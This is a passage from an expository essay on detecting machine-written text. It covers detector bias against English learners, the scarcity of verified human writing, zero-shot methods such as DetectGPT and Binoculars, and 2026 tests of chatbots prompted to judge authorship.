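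On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model gave their words high probabilities. Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were mistaking a limited vocabulary for machine writing.

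They tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.8%, even though a machine had edited every essay. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. These tests are better evidence about vocabulary than the comparison between the two groups, who were also writing for different assignments and were probably different ages. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

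Other researchers and companies have since used the same 91 essays to test newer detectors.

| Detector | Tested by | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors of early 2023, average | Liang and colleagues | 61.2% |
| GPTZero, after an update in October 2023 | Emi and Spero | 7.7% |
| Pangram, 2024 | Emi and Spero | 0% |
| Plagramme | Al Ali and colleagues | 23.1% |
| Pangram 3.3, 2026 | Masrour and colleagues | 0% |

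Emi and Spero kept the 91 essays out of Pangram's training data and attributed the result to the data they did use, which included many texts by English learners. Zero errors in 91 essays is weak evidence by itself, since the true error rate could still be above 3%. Their larger tests are more convincing, since Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by English learners in American schools, which puts the upper bound on its error rate for such essays at about 1 in 1,300. It flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

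These are the company's own figures, and Masrour and colleagues warn against relying on public benchmarks because developers can easily train on them. Pangram also uses a different method from the detectors of early 2023, so the learner texts may not be the only reason for its results. The problem persists in at least one detector, Plagramme. It wrongly flagged none of the American essays, and its scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the TOEFL essays were, so something other than low perplexity must have caused its errors.

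### Private genres and smaller languages

Some human writing, such as e-mail and student essays, was scarce long before ChatGPT because it was private, and even Pangram's pool contained little of either. Universities have archives of old applications and coursework, but few could publish the essays for others to train on. Isley and colleagues could test detectors on admissions essays because one university had kept them. GPTZero and Pangram both rarely labelled the older essays as machine-written, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts.

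Researchers can license some collections of human writing, but a licence doesn't make them larger or more varied. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses a licensed corpus of 5,138 essays by 2,569 Asian learners of English, all on either smoking in restaurants or part-time jobs. It adds 61,656 essays that twelve language models wrote on the same topics. Using more models would have produced more machine essays, but the human essays would still have covered only two topics.

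A detector can perform much worse on a genre missing from its training data. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Doughman, Afzal and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trained on scientific abstracts had an F1 of 0.95 on other abstracts but 0.60 on a collection of student and machine essays. It struggled to recognise the students' writing as human, whether the prose was simple or difficult.

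The shortage is worse in smaller languages. For their study of Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found 450 suitable essays by people who had studied the language for at least two years, but only 29 that were long enough and written by proficient learners. They trained a detector on newspapers, magazines and books from the Czech National Corpus, matched with text from the closed model GPT-4o. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of new human texts of the same kind as machine-generated, but it flagged 47.6% of the 450 learner essays, 26 of the 29 by proficient learners, and 66.2% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

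The detector also flagged 28.4% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, and the rate was that low only because the files happened to contain non-breaking spaces, an invisible character absent from the training data. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the rate rose to 57.6%. They suspect that the detector had learned to associate rare characters with human writers. GPT-4o had supplied all the machine text they needed for training, but the detector had seen too few kinds of human writing.

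Results for English learners don't carry over to Czech. The Czech learners' essays were less predictable to a language model than those of native schoolchildren, probably because Czech has complicated word endings and the learners made many mistakes with them. Detector builders therefore can't assume that learner essays in one language will protect learners of another.

For many languages, an early date is also a weaker guarantee of human authorship than it is for English, because websites published machine translations before ChatGPT existed. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their trusted human set for this reason. They also found pre-2022 English web texts to which someone had later added a machine-written summary.

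### Paying people to write

According to Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with leading detection companies, the only known way to get verified new human text is to pay people to write it. Dycke and colleagues show how much work this takes. They recruited 99 people through universities, writing workshops and the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and paid those who weren't volunteers at least the minimum wage. Each person wrote four texts of about 350 to 450 words in a session of roughly 90 minutes, in person or online, with a researcher present to give instructions.

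The participants wrote the first text without a language model and the other three with one. A text editor recorded every insertion, deletion and prompt. The researchers discarded any text into which a participant had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. This reduced the collection from 452 texts to 362, of which 95 were written entirely by people. The record can reveal pasted text, but a chatbot's answer retyped from a phone would be harder to spot.

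Dycke and colleagues consider the collection large enough to evaluate detectors but too small to train them. It is also too small to establish a low false positive rate, because a detector that flagged none of the 95 human texts could still have a rate of about 3%. The researchers didn't publish separate results for those 95 texts. They counted a text as human if a model had written less than half of it. Pangram flagged 15.5% of the texts in this broader group and GPTZero flagged 11.5%, but many of those flags may have been correct.

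The researchers don't report a total cost, but their schedule of four texts in 90 minutes, or about 22 minutes per text, allows a rough estimate. At that pace, writing the 30,000 human texts needed to support a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would take over 11,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the writers would cost about $170,000, and the builder would also have to pay supervisors and replace the discarded texts. By contrast, RAID's builders collected about 120,000 texts from closed models in two days.

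Paid writing may also differ from the writing that detectors are used to check. Someone who spends twenty minutes on a set topic, knowing that software is recording every edit, probably writes differently from a student revising coursework or an employee answering e-mail. Collectors can vary the tasks. Dycke and colleagues added scientific explanations and peer reviews, but collected only ten reviews. Desai and colleagues used another new collection, TwiceTold, in which people write stories in their own words from a model's ideas. It helps test whether a detector responds to prose or to plot, but it covers only fiction.

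The shortage of verified human writing would remain even if every owner of a closed model published its weights. Someone building a corpus could use the weights to generate machine text, but not to confirm that a person wrote a particular essay in 2026. Opening every model could make recent human writing even harder to verify, because watermarks would help filter machine text out of new collections, and users who run a model themselves can leave them out.

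## Detectors that need no labelled corpus: DetectGPT, Binoculars and the frontier models of 2026

A detector that needed no labelled training text would avoid much of the trouble with corpora, such as paying people to write essays and hurrying to collect samples from each new model. OpenAI tried a simple zero-shot detector on GPT-2 in 2019, and it did worse than counting words. Later methods did far better, and by late 2026 some general-purpose chatbots could match the best trained detectors when simply asked who had written a text. If detectors like these work, a shortage of labelled training text can't be what limits detection.

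### DetectGPT: what happens when the words change slightly

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) based *DetectGPT* on the hypothesis that replacing a few words in a language model's text with other reasonable words should make the text less probable according to that model, because the model tends to choose words to which it gives a high probability. People choose words for other reasons, so the same kind of change to a human text may raise or lower its probability.

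The detector measures the difference:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text x, and x̃ is a slightly altered version of x. Suppose a paragraph has a log probability of −300 and its altered versions average −312. The difference d is then 12, which suggests that a machine wrote the paragraph. If the altered versions average −301, d is only 1, and a human author is more likely.

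To make the altered versions, the researchers blanked out random pairs of adjacent words until they had removed 15% of the text. T5, a model that can fill in blanks, then supplied replacements. They repeated this about 100 times for each text and scored every version with the model they thought had generated the original. Dividing d by the standard deviation of the versions' scores improved the results a little. The detector flags a text if the final number is above a threshold.

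Mitchell and colleagues interpret d as a measure of curvature. Imagine texts as points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and let f be the log probability at each point. For a small random step z,

f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + g·z + ½ zᵀHz,

where g is the slope at x and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If steps in opposite directions are equally likely, the slope term averages to zero. If the steps also have unit variance in every direction and are uncorrelated, the last term averages to half the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). So d is approximately −½ tr(H), which is positive where the surface curves downwards on average, as it does at the top of a hill. Machine text tends to lie near such hilltops.

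On news articles written by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Training on a labelled corpus helped OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors on text like the corpus but was of little use elsewhere. On GPT-3's news articles, the larger trained detector had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for DetectGPT, but on GPT-3's answers to biomedical questions it had 0.71, compared with DetectGPT's 0.84. In a separate test on German news, the trained detectors failed completely, while DetectGPT did about as well as in English.

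### When the owner withholds the probabilities

DetectGPT can run without a model's weights, but it needs the probability that the model assigns to any text a user submits. In early 2023 GPT-3's API offered this for a fee. Because each text required about a hundred scores, Mitchell and colleagues cut their GPT-3 test from 500 examples per dataset to 150 to save money. ChatGPT, the model that worried teachers most, did not offer these scores, so DetectGPT could not work on it as designed.

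The usual solution is to score the text with a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three open models and found that detection worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Fast-DetectGPT* that DetectGPT's average AUC on text from five open models was 0.96 when each source model scored its own text and 0.87 when GPT-Neo, one of the five, scored everything. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where a surrogate was the only option, it was 0.72.

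Bao and colleagues then found a method that depends much less on the true source. Their detector leaves the text as it is. At each position, a model already has a probability for every token that could follow the words so far, so the detector can draw thousands of alternative tokens there without rewriting anything. It computes

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of these alternatives. Machine texts typically score about 3 and human texts about 0. One pass through the scoring model replaces about a hundred, and a test that took DetectGPT 22 hours took the new method four minutes.

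Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.99 on the five open models when the true source did the scoring. When one surrogate drew the alternatives and another scored them, the average was 0.97, slightly better than DetectGPT with the true probabilities. This surrogate version reached 0.93 on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it caught 80% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Within a year, the loss in AUC from not having the source's probabilities had fallen from about eight points to two. That comparison covers only open models, because outsiders couldn't run the full version on ChatGPT.

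The formula works because it combines two old measurements, the text's log probability and the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. On the five open models, log probability alone had an average AUC of 0.87, while entropy alone had 0.50, no better than guessing. Together, the detector can use them to measure whether a text is more predictable than its context suggests.

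*Glimpse* (December 2024) estimates the token probabilities that owners of closed models withhold. Fast-DetectGPT needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but an API may report them for only a few of the most likely tokens. In the example *Glimpse* gives, the most likely words after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. If an API reported only these three, the method would have to spread the remaining 0.28 over all other words. With these estimates, a closed model can act as the scorer if its API reports some probabilities, but a detector of this kind still needs a surrogate model if the API returns only text.

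### Binoculars and the capybara

Binoculars uses surrogates by design. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, wanted to fix a weakness of perplexity, the most common measure of how predictable a text is. For a text of L tokens, its logarithm is

log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability a model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Low perplexity is usually a sign of machine text.

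Predictability also depends on the prompt, which a detector rarely has. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Someone who knows the request would expect both "capybara" and "black holes" in the answer. Without the request, the combination looks very improbable, so a detector that relies on perplexity classifies the text as human-written.

Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how high the perplexity of any text in that context would be. It runs two closely related models, A and B, over the same text and computes their cross-perplexity:

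log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_A(v) log p_B(v)

The inner sum, taken over every token v in the vocabulary, gives the average improbability that B assigns to a next token generated by A. The Binoculars score is B's log PPL divided by this log X-PPL, and a low score indicates machine text.

Suppose at some point both models give one word a 70% chance and three others 10% each. With natural logarithms, the favourite has an improbability of 0.36, each of the others has 2.30, and a word drawn from those predictions averages 0.94. Text by a writer who nearly always chooses the favourite will have a ratio well below 1, while text by one who often chooses the others will have a ratio above 1. A strange subject increases both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels out.

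The capybara passage had a perplexity score of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Binoculars correctly flagged it because its score of 0.73 was below the threshold of 0.901. DetectGPT missed it, and GPTZero gave it a 49.71% chance of being machine-generated.

Binoculars scored text with two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model unrelated to ChatGPT. Hans and colleagues report that it nevertheless caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in collections of news, stories and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It did better than GPTZero and Ghostbuster, an open-source detector tuned to ChatGPT's output. Unlike Ghostbuster, Binoculars also detected text from Llama reliably.

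Binoculars needs the full set of predictions from two models that divide text into the same tokens. Open models supply these easily, but most closed ones don't. A detector of this type recognises text that a similar language model could have written, whether or not one did. A famous human passage that Falcon had memorised, for instance, would be very predictable to it, and Hans and colleagues list memorised text among the cases that users need to consider.

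### Zero-shot detectors on RAID

RAID was a harder test, in which Dugan and colleagues ran each method with its default open scoring models. The table gives recall on unaltered text at a 5% false positive rate.

| Generator | Access | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Closed | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-3 | Closed | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, chat | Open | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Cohere, chat | Closed | 95.4% | 85.1% |
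| Cohere | Closed | 94.8% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, chat | Open | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| MPT, chat | Open | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-2 | Open | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Mistral, base | Open | 62.3% | 58.2% |
| MPT, base | Open | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| **All texts** | | **79.6%** | **73.6%** |

Of the twelve detectors in the test, only Originality, at 85.0%, had a higher overall recall than Binoculars. GPTZero caught 66.5% and RADAR, the best of the freely available trained detectors, caught 70.9%. Binoculars also kept its recall better than the others as the permitted false positive rate fell. No threshold brought Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate below 0.88%, which would rule it out for most schools.

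These results count against the claim that closed models make detection harder. Binoculars caught almost all of ChatGPT's text without access to the model's weights or token probabilities, and without training on its text. But it missed more than half of the text from the base version of MPT, which anyone can download and study.

The repetition penalty, which only RAID's open models used, explains some of the difference, because it pushes a model away from its most likely words. The base models' text was also less predictable than the chat models'. Measured with Llama 7B, mean perplexity was 9.1 for RAID's human texts, 3.4 for ChatGPT's and 14.0 for those from MPT's base version, which were therefore less predictable than human writing. A surrogate that imitated ChatGPT more closely would not have corrected this. Knowing that the writer had used MPT with a penalty would have helped, but a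 detector in daily use has no way to find that out.

Zero-shot detectors assume that machines write more predictably than people, and they fail when that assumption is false, much as a detector trained on a narrow corpus fails on text unlike that corpus. But a trained detector can learn the exceptions from examples, as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector did once its developers added text from other decoding settings to its training data.

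### Asking the model

The instructor at Texas A&M who asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' assignments was in effect using a very poor zero-shot detector. A chatbot has no record of what it has written for other people, so ChatGPT could judge only from the prose, and in 2023 it had little basis for doing so.

*AI Has an Eye for AI*, a Substack post by n8programs, measured how this changed. In June 2026, n8programs gave a series of models 100 passages, half human and half machine-written, from a dataset published by Pangram. Each model had to answer in one word, with reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, from the spring of 2025, scored 71% and 69%. By early 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were above 90%.

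The next experiment tested whether the old models were too weak to detect machine-written prose or had never learned what it looked like. When n8programs added four human-written and four machine-written passages to the prompt, with labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to distinguish the two kinds of text. The labelled passages supplied most of the missing information about which was which.

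Newer models probably pick up this knowledge from their ordinary training data. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues cited an estimate that models generated 31.1% of the words in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. Most of that text is unlabelled, but people also post chatbot answers and say where they came from, and the public detection corpora are on the web too. A model that needs no labelled corpus may therefore have been trained on a huge informal one, which somewhat weakens the case against the data claim. Chatbots without any exposure to machine text seem to have been bad at detecting it.

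n8programs still advised against using such models as detectors. On a harder set of 1,526 passages, chosen because they had twice fooled another model, the best performer was GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, and it wrongly flagged 4.59% of the human texts. That rate would be lower on ordinary writing, since the selection removed all the easy cases. The writer disclosed that Pangram had paid for the API credits and that its chief executive had suggested the research.

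In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of machine-text detection on private writing samples, which models could not have seen in training. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors in this test.

### Seventy-two models and one prompt

Desai and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They gave 72 models from 13 developers, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same prompt with one document at a time. The models had no web access, tools or examples. The prompt required each model to identify who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas, with quotations and reasons, and to estimate the share of each that a machine had produced, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted 0.5 or more as machine-generated.

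The documents came from 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other genres. The researchers ran ten models on the full collection and scored them on the 36,427 documents for which all ten gave an answer. The table gives results on prose for some of these models and for two trained detectors, Pangram 4.1 and ProseLens, whose weights are open. The false positive rates come from the 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human-written.

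| Detector | Access | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully machine-generated texts caught | Human ideas in machine prose, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0.09% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
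| Pangram 4.1 | Closed | 0.00% | 96.7% | not scored |
| ProseLens | Open | 0.03% | 93.9% | 45.7% |

Carbon and Pangram each caught about 97% of fully machine-generated text, with one false positive between them. Carbon did this with only a prompt, while Pangram required millions of labelled human documents and repeated searches for its own mistakes.

The last column is harder to interpret because Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as machine prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain level, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. A chatbot's failure to flag one may reflect a more sensible definition of machine prose.

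All 72 models were tested on a smaller sample of 860 documents. Accuracy was averaged over the four combinations of human or machine ideas with human or machine prose. Claude Fable 5.2 was best at judging whether the prose was human or machine-written, with 94.4% accuracy. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 82.9%.

That 11.5-point gap overstates how much worse open models are at what most people want from a detector, which is telling fully human text from fully machine-generated text. Kimi correctly classified 98.7% of the fully human texts and 95.1% of the fully machine-generated ones, compared with 100% and 96.5% for Fable. Over half of the gap comes from stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Fable correctly classified the prose of all 50 as human and Kimi did so for 38. Because each kind of text counts equally, those 12 errors lowered Kimi's score by six points. Most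 of the rest of the gap comes from human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. Qwen3.8 27B, an open model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, correctly classified 99.6% of the fully human texts and 89.5% of the fully machine-generated ones.

On the same sample, average accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, from 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2, from late 2025. Across 61 models, the share of texts on which a model got both prose and ideas right correlated at 0.94 with an index of general ability. The newest models are the most capable and have also been trained on the most machine text, so these results do not settle whether ability or exposure matters more.

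Chatbots can be cheaper than specialised detectors, too. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents at its standard price, while Pangram 4.1 costs $376. Carbon cost the researchers about $93. The most accurate model in the sample, Fable 5.2, cost $195 per 1,000 documents. They left it out of the full test because running it on all 36,427 documents would have cost about $7,100.

Two of the twelve researchers work for companies with an interest in the results. Bradley Emi co-founded Pangram, which also gave the team credits for its detector, and John Wieting works at Google DeepMind, which makes Carbon. The main result is more credible because Pangram has little to gain from a finding that a general chatbot equals its product at a fraction of the price. The connection matters more where the researchers treated Pangram's verdicts as correct, as in one of their contamination checks.

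### Had the models seen the answers?

All 24 datasets were public, so the models could have been trained on these texts. A model might then identify a human story from its training data, or reproduce a published label, without assessing the prose. Pangram could have a similar advantage.

Desai and colleagues tested the detectors on 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. This is the best evidence against memorisation, although 200 stories in one genre can't rule out that memorisation helps somewhat elsewhere. They also found little sign that a model recognised its own writing more easily than another model's. DetectGPT had worked best when the model that wrote a text also scored it, but a chatbot asked to judge a text seems to have no such advantage.

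The next test used 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. The leading models' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of the articles, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram labelled human. Agreement with Pangram is weaker evidence than accuracy, because two detectors can make the same mistake.

Dates could have revealed which texts were human, since a model might conclude that no chatbot wrote a report about an event in 2015. Claude Opus 5.5 used this argument in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. Where it used the argument for human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy on prose dropped from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three strongest models in the full test each changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas, no more than when they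 ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to machine.

Chatbots can explain their verdicts, which trained detectors such as Pangram do not do. A teacher could check the quotations in the explanation and discuss them with a student. However, a date given as evidence may have had no effect on the verdict, so the explanation is not a reliable record of how the model reached it.

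### What these detectors still require

No one built a labelled corpus to train Carbon as a detector, but Desai and colleagues needed existing labelled corpora to show that it works as one. Given the same prompt, the open model Nemotron 3.5 caught only 56.0% of fully machine-generated texts. Google's cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, wrongly flagged 18.2% of the human texts in the full collection. At that rate, a school that chose it to save money would accuse 182 of every 1,000 honest students. Both models return verdicts as readily as Carbon does, so researchers can compare their accuracy only by testing them on texts of known origin.

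Even 9,687 trusted human texts are too few to measure very low false positive rates precisely. Pangram flagged none of them, but by the 3/*n* rule its actual false positive rate on such writing could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,200. Carbon flagged one, which raises its upper bound to 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000. Desai and colleagues therefore decline to rank the best detectors by false positives. If a chatbot's owner promised the rate that Pangram advertises, checking that promise would require a test several times larger.

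Users who need to limit false positives also need labelled text to set a threshold. With the false positive rate capped at 1%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's recall on all machine prose fell from 82.7% to 62.0%. Opus 5.5's recall rose from 93.0% to 96.1%, because the cap allowed a looser threshold than 0.5. Users who accept a model's answer as given cannot choose the balance between false positives and missed machine text.

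DetectGPT needed probabilities from the model that might have written the text, a problem that surrogate models largely solved. A prompted detector needs only text output from an API, but the models that judge text best are closed. The weights of Falcon-7B will still give the same Binoculars score in ten years, whereas Carbon will work as a detector only for as long as Google offers it, at the price Google sets.

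The model owner's safeguards can also affect the results. In another part of their study, Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the Reddit users behind 1,258 comments. It gave no answer for 323 comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API. The researchers report that refusals were generally rarer through the API in the detection tests too. A detector tested through one route may therefore give different results to someone who uses the same model through another.

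That experiment suggests a risk to writers' anonymity. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. An editor who asks such a model whether a machine wrote an anonymous review is giving the review to a system that can often identify the reviewer. Researchers or journals with confidentiality rules may have to run an open model on their own computers and accept more errors.

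Owners also withdraw and update their models. A university that relied on Claude Fable 5 to check theses would have needed another detector while the model was withdrawn in June 2026. Anyone who had measured GPT-5.6's false positive rate in July would have had to measure it again after the August update.
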